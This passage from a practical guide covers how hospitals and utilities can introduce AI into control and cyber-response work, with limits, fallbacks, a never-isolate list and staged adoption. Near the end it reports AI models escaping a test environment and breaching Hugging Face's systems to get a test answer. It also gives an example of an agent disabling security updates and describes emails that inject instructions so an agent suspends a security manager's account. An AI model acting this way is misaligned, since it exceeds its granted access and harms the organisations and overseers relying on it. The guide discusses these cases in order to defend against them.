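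Even a perfect model can receive a false reading from a broken sensor or lose power. HSE advises designers to favour simple technical solutions over complex ones, and a float switch is easier to test than an AI model. Where false trips are a serious problem, the utility can reduce them without involving the AI by adding a second or third independent sensor and requiring two to agree before the trip acts.

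### Using AI inside a safety function

Some engineers want to put AI into the safety system itself. The best argument is that simple devices can't detect every danger. A float switch can't recognise a worker who has fallen beside a machine, but a camera with a trained model might.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The town's chlorine trip is an example of the second. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so a vendor can't use it to prove that a product is safe.

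A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Its first part is titled "Requirements" and covers the same three uses, according to BSI, the British standards body. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A vendor that claims to follow TS 22440 should say which part and version it follows, and whether anyone independent has checked.

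Older rules were stricter in places. The 2003 edition of IEC's functional safety standard ruled out artificial intelligence in general-purpose safety controllers that a plant chose for level 2 functions because of their past record. BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the 2016 edition that replaced it, and designers should work from the current text. CISA and its partners also warn that AI may not meet the safety certification that critical infrastructure requires.

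Using AI to help design a safety function is less risky if an engineer checks the result, but the safety function and the AI control system can still share a fault. If the same model writes the trip's logic and later controls the dose, one mistake about chlorine could appear in both. The engineer should work out the trip point from the chemistry before looking at the model's output.

If a hospital or utility wants AI to detect dangers its equipment misses, the safest arrangement is to let the AI request a trip (an automatic safety shutdown) but never block, delay or reset one. The conventional trip then works as before if the AI fails, and the facility claims no more than a tenfold risk reduction for the AI's warning. This arrangement suits equipment that can stop safely, such as a pump with a standby. For a ventilator or an oxygen supply, where a needless stop could kill a patient, the AI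 should only raise an alarm.

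## Automatic actions within fixed limits

Once a hospital or utility has safety equipment that works without the AI, it can consider moving a tool to the last stage, in which the tool acts automatically within fixed limits. Someone has to write those limits precisely enough for an ordinary controller to enforce them.

The invented town's next candidate is a tool that schedules the pumps filling a storage tank so that they run when electricity is cheap. It has met the promotion criteria for the earlier stages. The task suits automation because the decisions are frequent, anyone can restart a pump, and the tank's level changes over hours. A delay of a few seconds therefore makes no difference to the tank, although CISA and its partners warn that AI may be too slow for some industrial equipment that requires strict timing.

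### Writing the limits

A complete specification has seven parts. The settings below are invented.

| Limit | Setting for the tank tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted equipment | Pumps 1 and 2, but not the standby pump or any valve | Staff always have a pump the tool can't stop |
| Range | New commands only while the tank is between 65% and 85% full | Leaves time to correct a wrong stop or prevent an overflow |
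| Rate of change | One pump at a time, at least five minutes apart | Avoids pressure surges in the pipes |
| Actions per hour | At most four starts or stops | Frequent starts overheat the motors |
| Expiry time | Each command ends after one hour | A wrong command doesn't last indefinitely if the AI crashes |
| Required inputs | Two level readings that agree, and an outflow reading, all less than five minutes old | The tool can't act on missing or stale data |
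| State restored on failure | The ordinary level controller, which fills the tank to 80% | The town still gets water |

The limits depend on each other. Suppose a tool is allowed to change a chlorine target by 0.05 milligrams per litre, up to four times an hour. Each change is small, but without a limit on the range of allowed values, the tool could raise the target by 4.8 milligrams per litre in a day.

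The pump controller should store the limits and check every command against them. The AI's account can send start and stop commands, but it can't edit the limits or the controller's program. Limits written only in a language model's instructions or the vendor's cloud software are much weaker, because the model may not follow its instructions and the vendor can change the software at any time.

The controller should reject and log any command outside the limits. Trimming the command to the nearest permitted value would hide a fault, since a command for ten times the maximum dose probably results from misread data. After three rejected commands in an hour, for example, the controller could switch to the fallback and alert an operator.

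Jones and colleagues suggest that a failing AI system might return to conservative, rule-based operation rather than stop altogether. They also ask whether operators can take over without restarting or reconfiguring it. For the tank, the AI should send the controller a signal every minute, and the controller should take over if five in a row don't arrive. It should then start the pumps one at a time to avoid a pressure surge.

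### How long can a wrong command last?

The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and loses 50 cubic metres, or 5% of its capacity, every hour that its pumps are stopped. At 50% full, an interlock with its own float switch starts the pumps, whatever the AI has commanded.

The most dangerous stop the controller will accept is one at 65%. There are then 150 cubic metres above the interlock level, which last three hours. The command expires after one hour and the controller should restart the pumps. If they don't start, staff have two hours to correct the problem before the level reaches the interlock. In general:

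time for correction = (volume above the interlock ÷ outflow) − expiry time

If demand doubles to 100 cubic metres an hour, the same 150 cubic metres last an hour and a half, which leaves staff 30 minutes to respond after the command expires. In the table, the operator on call is assumed to need an hour to reach the pumps.

| Outflow (cubic metres an hour) | Time from 65% to 50% | Time left after a one-hour command | Enough? |
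|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 hours | 2 hours | Yes |
| 75 | 2 hours | 1 hour | Just |
| 100 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
| 200 | 45 minutes | None, because the interlock acts first | No |

The town must therefore tighten the limits when outflow passes 75 cubic metres an hour. At 100, it could raise the lower limit to 70% or shorten the commands to 30 minutes, and either change would restore the hour the operator needs. Restoring the original two hours would require raising the lower limit to 80%, which would leave the tool little room for scheduling. Shortening the commands alone would not be enough, because even an immediate correction would leave the operator only an hour and a half.

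If demand reaches 200 cubic metres an hour, as it might during a large fire, stopping the pumps for an hour would leave too little time even if the tank started at 85%. The tool should then lose its authority, and the ordinary controller should keep the pumps running.

The controller has to make these changes itself, using measured outflow and settings that staff approved in advance. It should also keep checking after it accepts a command. If a main bursts ten minutes into a permitted stop, the controller should cancel the stop at once.

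The calculation can be too optimistic for two reasons. If the level sensor reads five percentage points too high, a tool that stops the pumps at a reading of 65% is actually stopping them at 60%, and the time to correct the stop at normal demand falls from two hours to one. Restarting the pumps refills the tank only if they deliver more water than the town is using. If they can deliver 90 cubic metres an hour and demand is 100, the level keeps falling, so the tool shouldn't stop them on such a day.

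The team should repeat the calculation for the upper limit, where the danger is overflow and the worst case is a night when almost nobody uses water.

### From recommendations to direct control at Google

In 2018, Google gave an AI tool direct control of cooling in its data centres. For about two years before that, the tool had recommended changes to fans, ventilation and other equipment, and staff decided whether to make them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the recommendations cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%. But the operators said carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

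*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against safety constraints the operators had defined. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

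If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time.

The improvement in cooling efficiency over historical performance rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, according to the developers. Google had set narrow limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

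In a related project, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* that a learning controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours. They also warned that unexpected events and the risk of expensive failures often complicate the use of such controllers on physical equipment. A town with one water supply can tolerate fewer of these failures than Google could.

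### Field results from wastewater plants

The strongest recent evidence comes from French wastewater plants that use AI to control aeration. The blowers that supply air to pollution-eating bacteria usually use more than half of a plant's electricity. Conventional controllers tend to supply more air than the bacteria need, because too little risks breaking the plant's discharge limits, while too much mainly wastes electricity. The AI, from the French company Purecontrol, forecasts the incoming pollution and sends new targets to the plant's existing controllers. It saves electricity by reducing this safety margin, so the lower limit on air is the most important one to set correctly.

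*Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) covers the period from January 2022 to July 2025 at 164 plants operated by Veolia, an environmental services company. The researchers estimated the AI's effect using differences in when plants adopted it and times when it stopped working. Full-time AI control reduced electricity use by 5.4% over the first ten weeks (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 8.7%). Electricity costs fell by 8.2%, partly because the AI cut consumption most when prices were high.

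Water quality improved as well. Average ammonium in the treated water fell by 0.29 milligrams per litre from 1.73, and nitrate fell by 0.51 milligrams per litre from 1.97. The odds of meeting the ammonium limit rose by about 79%. Phosphate, which depends less on aeration, didn't change significantly.

The researchers are academics, but their data came from Veolia and Purecontrol, and the plants had volunteered. The researchers measured energy and water quality, but not how often a local controller had to block a dangerous command. Wastewater results are also of little use for judging chlorine dosing, where one bad hour can affect drinking water.

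The AI was off 42% of the time after installation, so the plants often fell back on their older controls. Plant managers had withdrawn the AI's authority in 46% of those hours, Purecontrol's staff had taken over in 24%, and connection failures accounted for the other 30%. Installation reduced electricity use by only 3%, including the hours when the AI was off, and buyers should use that figure in their budgets.

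When the AI was installed but off, electricity use was 2.8% higher than before installation. Abitbol and colleagues considered whether staff had become less attentive or lost skills. But the increase was no longer significant after they accounted for weeks with deliberate shutdowns, so those weeks may have been harder for the plants.

The rollout didn't follow the stages recommended here. For two or three months before full AI control, Purecontrol set the plants' thresholds remotely while its models learned. A more cautious operator would keep control of the thresholds and run the model silently during that time. The plants did have a good rule on required inputs. Staff had to test ammonium and nitrate at least every ten days, and a long gap in the samples could stop the AI.

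*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes sensor data from full-scale plants as irregular, with many missing readings. A controller that rejects every command with a missing input may therefore reject many commands, so the team should count the gaps in its old records before choosing a rule for missing inputs.

A limit can also be too tight. In the French results, plants under AI control used more electricity than the others during hours of heavy rain, but they returned to normal sooner. On days with the most intense rain, the AI offset nearly all the extra electricity that conventional plants used. A strict limit on how fast the blowers could speed up might have prevented these savings, so the team should test each limit on data from storms as well as ordinary days.

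Vendors report larger savings. SUEZ's *Driving Energy Efficiency and Operational Control at Elancourt WWTP* claims that the company's software reduced energy use by 15% and electricity costs by 18% at one French plant. That may be true, but a company is likely to publicise one of its best results, and Abitbol and colleagues found no significant saving at the plants that were already most efficient. A buyer should also ask whether a percentage is measured against the whole plant's energy use. The 5.4% is, and the same saving would be about twice as large a percentage of the energy used for aeration alone.

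*Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control* describes another autonomous system, at a single full-scale plant treating wastewater with a high nitrogen load. According to the paper, few researchers have demonstrated AI at that scale.

### Grid voltage and hospital buildings

Some recent research on distribution grids is at an earlier stage. A utility has to keep voltage within set limits as demand and solar generation change, and researchers are training AI controllers to do this with batteries and other equipment. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, tested their method in case studies on energy storage rather than at a working utility. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) warns that most existing methods lack explicit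 safety mechanisms during training, which can lead to unsafe voltages and stress on equipment.

A utility should first test such a controller offline. For automatic switching, Chattanooga's fixed-rule system is a better example to follow because it has restored power to customers during actual storms.

Heating and cooling are a more promising place for a hospital to start, though the field evidence here comes from a house. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares a controller that learns from experience with one that plans using a model of the building. It estimates that the learning controller would take about one-third less engineering effort to install in another house. But the learning controller was difficult to start safely, and its model didn't fully match the real equipment.

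A hospital could let a tool adjust office temperatures by up to 1 °C either way, at no more than 0.5 °C an hour. If a reading goes missing, the ordinary thermostat would take over. Operating theatres and isolation rooms should stay on conventional control, since their airflow helps prevent infection.

### Closed-loop medical devices

Some medical devices already adjust treatment automatically. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* defines closed-loop devices as those that change a therapy in response to measurements from the patient to reach a target the user has set. Examples include insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose and ventilators that adjust themselves. Many use conventional control rules rather than machine learning, but the problem of limiting an automatic action is the same.

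The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of these controllers. In the US, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers recommendations on design, testing and labelling. FDA says the guidance isn't binding and manufacturers can use other approaches. In its summary of the guidance, RegDesk describes a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

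Clinicians have to choose the fallback state for each treatment. An insulin pump can often return to a preset background rate. A ventilator has to keep the patient breathing at settings a clinician has chosen. The choice is harder for a pump giving a drug that raises blood pressure, because stopping the drug suddenly could let the pressure collapse, but continuing at the same dose is safe only for a while. A sensible fallback is to keep the dose unchanged briefly, sound an alarm and have a clinician take over.

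*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that automatically control vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The potential benefit is large, since observational data suggest that patients on the vasopressor norepinephrine are outside their target range about half the time under current practice.

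An early system switched the drug on when blood pressure fell below the patient's baseline and off when it rose above it. The system kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, but staff had to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the cuff. Later systems kept pressure closer to the target by adjusting the dose in proportion to how far pressure was from the target, within fixed limits of 0 and 60 millilitres an hour.

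Felippe and colleagues are especially concerned about missing readings. A controller may keep using the last value, which is acceptable for a very short gap but dangerous for a long one. If the last reading was low, some controllers will keep raising the dose even after the patient has recovered. For systems that use an ordinary blood pressure cuff, the review recommends alarms for missed readings, small dose steps and a call to the clinician after two missed readings in a row.

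The sensor also determines how fast a controller can safely act. The delay between a change in blood pressure and the drug's effect is 2 to 4 minutes with a cuff, and 10 to 30 seconds in some systems that measure pressure inside an artery. A hospital that replaces an arterial line with a cuff shouldn't keep the faster system's settings.

### Failures inside the limits

A tool can stay within every limit and still cause harm. Some failures appear only when someone compares several machines or looks at a longer period.

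Several permitted actions can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the town has four tanks, each with its own tool, and the treatment plant can supply 300 cubic metres an hour. Electricity gets cheaper at 10 p.m., so each tool starts a pump that draws 100 cubic metres an hour, and pressure falls across the town. Each tool's log looks normal, but the problem appears in the total flow and in the number of pumps that start within the same few minutes. A shared limit of three pumps running at once would prevent it.

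Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem on the grid, where separately trained controllers could together push the voltage outside its limits. They added a coordination step that corrects the controllers' actions while the controllers are running.

Harm can also build up over months, as in Bochman's invented case of the pump schedule that slowly weakened a town's pipes. The utility can check for this by comparing weekly totals, such as pump starts and large pressure changes, with those from the same weeks before it introduced the AI. If the number of large pressure changes has doubled, an engineer should check how they are affecting the pipes, even if every change was within the limits.

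Two controllers can also work against each other. The tank tool may stop a pump to wait for cheaper electricity, and a separate pressure controller may start it again a few minutes later. In the data, the commands reverse at regular intervals and the level or pressure rises and falls in a regular cycle. The limit on actions per hour protects the motor but doesn't end the conflict. The solution is to give one controller the final decision over each pump, and to make the AI wait until the effect of its last action has been measured.

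A single controller can produce the same wave if it acts before its previous action has taken effect. The early blood-pressure system oscillated because it could only turn the drug fully on or off. Making smaller adjustments or waiting longer between them usually helps more than improving the forecast.

A faulty sensor can make a harmful action look correct. Suppose a fault freezes both of the tank's level readings at 75%. The tool stops the pumps and sends a new stop command each time the last one expires. The controller accepts each command because the apparent level is within range, so the one-hour expiry no longer protects the tank. A rule that the pumps can't stay off for more than three hours in a row would help, because it relies only on a clock and not on the level readings.

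The fault is easy to see by comparing the level with the flow, and the controller can do this automatically. With the pumps off and 50 cubic metres leaving every hour, the level should fall by five percentage points an hour, so if the measured level stays flat, at least one reading is wrong. Slow drift is harder to spot because the measured level still changes, but the gap between it and the level calculated from the flows will grow from week to week.

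Staff may also widen a limit without reviewing it. For example, someone lowers the tank's minimum from 65% to 60% during a week of low demand in winter to save more electricity, and nobody changes it back. In July, demand reaches 100 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the 100 cubic metres between 60% and the interlock last one hour, so the interlock has to act just as the command expires, and staff have no time to correct anything.

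The first sign that the limits have changed is a controller setting that doesn't match the approved copy. A program can check for this every day. Later signs are commands at levels the tool couldn't previously use, a lower daily minimum level and more frequent interlock activations. Jones and colleagues ask utilities to decide who can approve changes to an AI system. Changes to its limits need the same approval.

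There are good reasons to widen limits, as Google planned to do. The tool's owner should change one limit at a time, repeat the calculation for the highest expected demand and set a date when the old limit returns unless someone reapproves the new one. If the tool spends most of its time at a limit, people will probably ask for a wider one, but they should first check what would happen if the tool's next decision at the wider limit were wrong.

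## Automatic response to cyberattacks

Staff have hours to correct a bad command from the tank tool, but they may have only minutes to stop a cyberattack, because an intruder can move from one computer to the next while an analyst is still reading the first alert. However, a tool that responds automatically can stop care, water or power if it disconnects the wrong machine. Cyber response is the hardest case for gradual adoption because waiting for approval and acting without it can both cause an outage.

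### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used in industry. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), written with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and EPA, reports that attackers are using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Energy and water are among the most targeted sectors. The targeted models include safety controllers, so a utility can't assume that an attacker will leave its safety system alone.

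The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying sites and preparing to disrupt them later. Their advisory doesn't show that AI-written scripts have already shut down a plant, and it doesn't name the attackers. Drives & Controls (2026) reports that the agencies had recently issued a separate warning about Iran-affiliated attackers, and that reports then emerged of hackers targeting water systems in seven or more states. The damage so far seems limited. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes changes in water pressure in some towns and precautionary notices to boil water.

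The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. Another security company, Gambit Security, had recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written scripts. The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data collected. Within hours, Claude had identified a server that connects the office network to industrial equipment, although the attacker had not previously aimed to target such equipment. Automated attempts to log in to that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial network.

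Dragos, which sells industrial monitoring, concludes that current AI models help attackers find industrial equipment sooner but don't give them new ways to attack it. The conclusion that AI adds no new attack methods is easier to believe because Dragos has more to gain from reporting a greater threat.

The main defences the agencies recommend against the Siemens threat don't require AI. The agencies want owners to list their controllers, install security patches, keep controllers off the internet and restrict who can log in. An owner may not know that a controller is exposed, because a contractor may have set up remote access to it, so somebody has to ask the contractor.

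When a utility installs an AI monitoring tool, staff who expect the new software may mistake a malicious program disguised as monitoring software for it. The utility should record which monitoring programs it has approved and which computers they run on, and investigate any that don't match the record.

### Which responses to automate first

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published advice on using AI for cyber defence. The agency suggests using AI to combine related alerts into an explanation of an incident, draft updates and propose ways to contain an attack. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and having a person approve any high-impact action.

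The table turns that advice into an order of adoption. The limits are examples.

| Step | If the tool is wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise alerts | An analyst misses an attack | Every statement links to the original alert, and the most serious alerts still go straight to a person |
| 2. Draft response steps | An analyst follows bad advice | The draft cites the written procedure, and a person carries out each step |
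| 3. Block a known malicious message | A genuine message arrives late | Only copies of a message that staff have confirmed as malicious; the tool holds them and can't delete them |
| 4. Isolate an office computer | One person can't work | Only computers on an approved list, and at most five an hour |
| 5. Suspend an account | One person loses access to every system | No clinical, on-call, emergency or software accounts |
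| 6. Separate the business and operational networks | The plant loses remote support and shared data | Only a tested plan that managers and operators approved in advance |

Suspending an account comes after isolating a computer because it has a wider effect. A planner whose laptop is isolated can borrow a colleague's, but a suspended account won't work on any computer in the building. Some accounts belong to software, and if the tool suspends the one used to deliver laboratory results, doctors across the hospital stop receiving them.

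The limit of five isolations an hour guards against a bad rule or faulty update that makes hundreds of healthy computers look infected. It also guards against an attacker who might try to trick the tool into disconnecting healthy computers. Before isolating a sixth computer within the hour, the tool should stop and call a person, who may well decide that the attack is real and continue the isolations.

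Official advice differs somewhat on how far down this table an AI agent should go. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, in their guidance on agents, say organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice, published the same month, describes AI running several response plans in parallel at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. An organisation can follow both if the agent only identifies the problem and ordinary software carries out the response. Such software already exists. The directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) distinguishes SIEM platforms, which collect and analyse security logs, from SOAR platforms, which can also respond automatically. A buyer should ask which type a vendor is selling, because only a SOAR platform can disconnect anything.

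### What 20 wrong isolations cost

Suppose a hospital's tool isolates 400 computers a month with 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the isolated computers really were compromised. The other 5% were not:

400 × 0.05 = 20 wrongful isolations a month

That is 240 a year. If all 20 are office laptops and each owner loses two hours before the help desk reconnects the machine, the hospital loses 40 hours of work a month. Many hospitals would accept that to stop 380 real infections from spreading.

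Suppose one of the 20 is the server that controls the medication cabinets on the wards. It is offline for 40 minutes, and 300 patients get their medicines late. Most of them come to no harm, but one may have been waiting for a drug to stop a seizure. The monthly report still shows 95% precision, because precision does not measure how much harm each error causes.

A short calculation shows how precise the tool needs to be for each machine. Let *W* be the harm from a needless isolation, and *B* the harm avoided by isolating a compromised machine at once instead of waiting for a person to check. Acting automatically is better when:

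precision > *W* ÷ (*W* + *B*)

The ratios below are invented.

| | Office laptop | Medication-dispensing server |
|---|---|---|
| Needless isolation | One person loses two hours | 300 patients get medicines late |
| Needless isolation compared with a ten-minute delay in a real attack | One-tenth as bad | 50 times as bad |
| Precision needed | 9% | 98% |

At 95% accuracy, the tool easily qualifies to isolate laptops but not the server. The hospital also couldn't prove that the tool had reached 98% on the server. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take about 150 consecutive correct isolations of similar servers, and a hospital is unlikely to suffer that many real attacks on its medication servers.

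As with the pump tool's subgroups, overall precision can be high even when the tool does badly on one type of device. For example, the 20 mistakes among the 400 isolations might involve 14 of 390 laptops and six of ten servers. The tool could easily make such mistakes because servers do things that would be suspicious on a laptop, such as copying thousands of files at 2 a.m. for a backup. The hospital also has to count missed attacks, which precision doesn't measure.

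A silent trial can be short, at least for office computers. If the tool only records which computers it would have isolated, the hospital has 400 cases after a month, and 380 correct ones would put the true precision between roughly 92% and 97%. Checking every case would take an analyst 133 hours at 20 minutes each, so a small team might check a random quarter and accept a wider range. These ranges are valid only if the cases are independent, and one bad rule can produce 50 identical mistakes in an afternoon.

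Night is the best time to begin isolating office laptops automatically. Few people are using them, so a mistake disrupts little work, and nobody may be available to approve a recommendation. Analysts can keep approving isolations during the day until they trust the tool. Computers on hospital wards need different treatment because nurses use them all night.

The tool will also need maintenance. In earlier advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warned that a SOAR platform may significantly disrupt services if it acts on ordinary network activity, and that staff have to keep adjusting and testing it as the network changes. A hospital that budgets for the licence but not for this work will probably have more than 20 mistakes a month.

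### Passive monitoring for industrial and medical equipment

*Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the choice between intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and alert an operator, and intrusion prevention systems, which can also block or quarantine traffic. Wrongly blocking a message usually causes a delay on an office network, but on a plant network it might stop an operator's command to start the standby pump.

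Passive monitoring should therefore come first on OT and medical devices. The tool analyses a copy of the traffic, so a mistake may send an operator a false alarm but won't stop a pump. NCSC adds that monitoring and analytics systems shouldn't have any direct control over OT equipment. A utility that follows this advice will have the tool alert a person who can act, and won't later allow it to block traffic itself, however good its record is.

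Industrial networks also suit this kind of monitoring because controllers repeatedly send the same few commands, so an unusual one is easier to spot. The Siemens advisory suggests looking for changes to a controller that have no matching work order. Automating this check requires linking the maintenance records to the monitoring tool, but a supervisor at a small plant could compare work orders with controller changes by hand every week.

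Staff may turn off some alerts during maintenance, such as when a contractor reprograms a controller, and the NCSC warns that attackers could use this to hide their activity. Somebody has to confirm that the work is genuine and that the alerts come back on when it ends.

### The never-isolate list

A never-isolate list names the equipment that no automatic response may disconnect. A person can still disconnect it after checking that patients or customers are safe without it. NCSC offers some support for this, advising that certain data flows may need to be exempt from isolation if losing them would create unsafe conditions or have a national impact. The entries below are a starting point.

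| Site | Never isolate automatically | What isolation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Ventilators, infusion pumps, patient monitors and the servers that relay their alarms | A nurse doesn't hear that a patient is in trouble |
| Hospital | Medication-dispensing and laboratory-result servers | Treatment is late on every ward |
| Power utility | Breaker controls, protective relays and their links to the control room | Operators can't see the grid or switch lines |
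| Water utility | Chemical-dosing controllers, their trips and tank-level signals | Staff lose sight of water quality or pressure |
| All three | Emergency telephones and radios, and the login, network-address and time services that listed equipment uses | Working equipment becomes unusable |

The last row is the easiest to miss. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and international partners published a guide to isolating vital systems. It lists services that plants and offices often share without anyone planning it, including login directories, shared storage, backups and clocks. Suppose the response tool correctly isolates an infected office login server. If the operators' screens at the water plant use the same server, nobody on the next shift can log in. The operators lose control of the dosing controller, even though it was on the list and the tool never touched it.

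Nurses, engineers and operators should write the list, because a security analyst may not know what a server named "APP-07" does. The software that isolates equipment should store the list and block any request that conflicts with it. An instruction in the model's prompt isn't enough, as with the tank tool's limits. Equipment that nobody has classified should count as listed until someone identifies it.

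The list could give an attacker a safe place to hide, so listed equipment needs closer monitoring, fewer connections and a named person who answers alerts at any hour. Staff can also often cut off the attacker without disconnecting the equipment. For example, if the company that maintains a hospital's infusion pumps is hacked, the hospital can suspend that company's remote access while the pumps keep running. NCSC describes this as isolating one service or route, and notes that it is possible only if the network already has separate controls for each.

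### Separating the business and operational networks

The last step in the order of adoption is to cut the connections between the business and operational networks. CISA promotes planning for this through the CI Fortify initiative. The American Hospital Association (2026) told hospitals in May that such isolation could let essential services continue through an emergency instead of shutting down completely.

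The July guide from Australia and its partners gives an example of a gradual plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the operational network.
2. Stop remote access from computers inside the company's own buildings.
3. Cut all connections between operational and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other organisations' operational networks.
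5. Isolate the operational network and its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. A confirmed intruder on the office network might trigger the first step, while the third might require signs that the intruder is trying to reach the plant.

The first step is the most suitable for automation because it takes seconds and staff can reverse it. However, it would cut off an engineer repairing a fault from home, so the plan should require a call to the control room. From the third step onwards, a shift supervisor should make the decision, because cutting those links can interrupt data exchange with neighbouring utilities and force staff to do some jobs by hand. The AI can recommend the step and show the evidence, and the supervisor can carry it out with a single switch.

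The utility should test the whole plan before automating even the first step. The guide recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time may not reveal everything they depend on. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water utilities to begin by listing every connection to the plant, including those that vendors use. After isolation, staff need to keep checking that nobody has reconnected the networks. Isolation also becomes riskier the longer it lasts, because systems miss security updates and staff start carrying files on USB sticks, which can introduce malware.

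### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solution to the test.

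OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test doesn't show how often a commercial product would behave this way. But there was at least one other case. Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that separate incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had each compromised multiple companies. He argues that infrastructure operators should treat them as near-misses.

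A response agent has a goal, access to security tools and permission to change other computers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to minimise infections could similarly disconnect every computer in a hospital. The agent's permissions have to make that impossible, whatever the model outputs.

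An attacker may also be able to hide instructions in what the agent reads, such as an email, a file name or a log entry. For example, the attacker could falsely report in an email that the security manager's account has been compromised. If the agent suspends the account, it locks out the person most likely to notice the attack, and the suspension appears in the log as a routine action by a trusted program.

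These dangers call for four controls on a response agent.

The system should use one account to read alerts and another to carry out responses. Alerts can contain text written by the attacker, so the account that reads them can't change anything. The response account accepts only short, fixed requests, such as "isolate laptop 214", and checks each one against the approved list. It can't create accounts, edit firewall rules or change its own permissions.

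**Short-lived permissions.** A separate program can give the agent permission to isolate one computer for five minutes, then withdraw it. This is safer than giving the agent a permanent administrator password, which an intruder could steal and use at any time. The agencies recommend short-lived credentials, issued only when needed, for any high-impact action. The program that issues them must not rely on the agent's own assessment that an action is low-risk, since the agencies want people to decide in advance which actions need approval.

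The agent's actions should be logged on a separate system, where the agent can't edit or delete entries. The agencies would hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. The log should include what the agent read before it acted, because otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the agent made a bad judgement or followed a planted instruction.

The hospital or utility should be able to stop the agent by cancelling its credentials and blocking its network connection, from a system the agent can't log in to. A "pause" button in the agent's own software depends on that software working properly. In the OpenAI test, the models exploited a flaw in software on the developer's own systems, which is a good reason not to rely on such a button.

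Stopping the agent shouldn't reconnect the computers it has isolated, because some of them will be infected. Unlike the tank tool's commands, which expire by themselves, the isolation should last until a person has checked the computer. The help desk therefore needs its own way to reconnect computers when the agent is off.

The team should test these controls on a test network before the agent goes live, and again after every model update. A tester can plant an email that asks the agent to suspend an administrator. The tester can also request the isolation of a system on the never-isolate list, use the agent's account to try to delete a log entry, and press the stop button in the middle of an action.

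### The cost of slow adoption

Caution also carries risks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that attackers can use AI to develop a way to exploit a new flaw within hours. Simonovich says it takes 15 minutes to discover and exploit a new flaw, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. His figures exaggerate the gap because they compare the fastest attacks with the whole recovery. Even so, an organisation that takes a month to install an urgent patch gives attackers a long time to exploit the flaw.

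The directorate therefore wants boards to accept more short outages of internet-facing services, and an occasional bad patch, in return for faster repairs. It supports automatic patching where the risk is low or staff can easily reverse the change. This approach is reasonable for a billing website but would be reckless for a ventilator or a dosing controller. The Siemens advisory tells owners to test controller updates before installing them.

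Slow adoption harms small organisations the most. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical Midwestern utility has one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. If that person works 40 hours a week, nobody watches the network for the other 128. An attack that starts on Friday evening could run until Monday morning. A tool that isolates office laptops outside working hours is therefore useful even if it sometimes isolates one by mistake.

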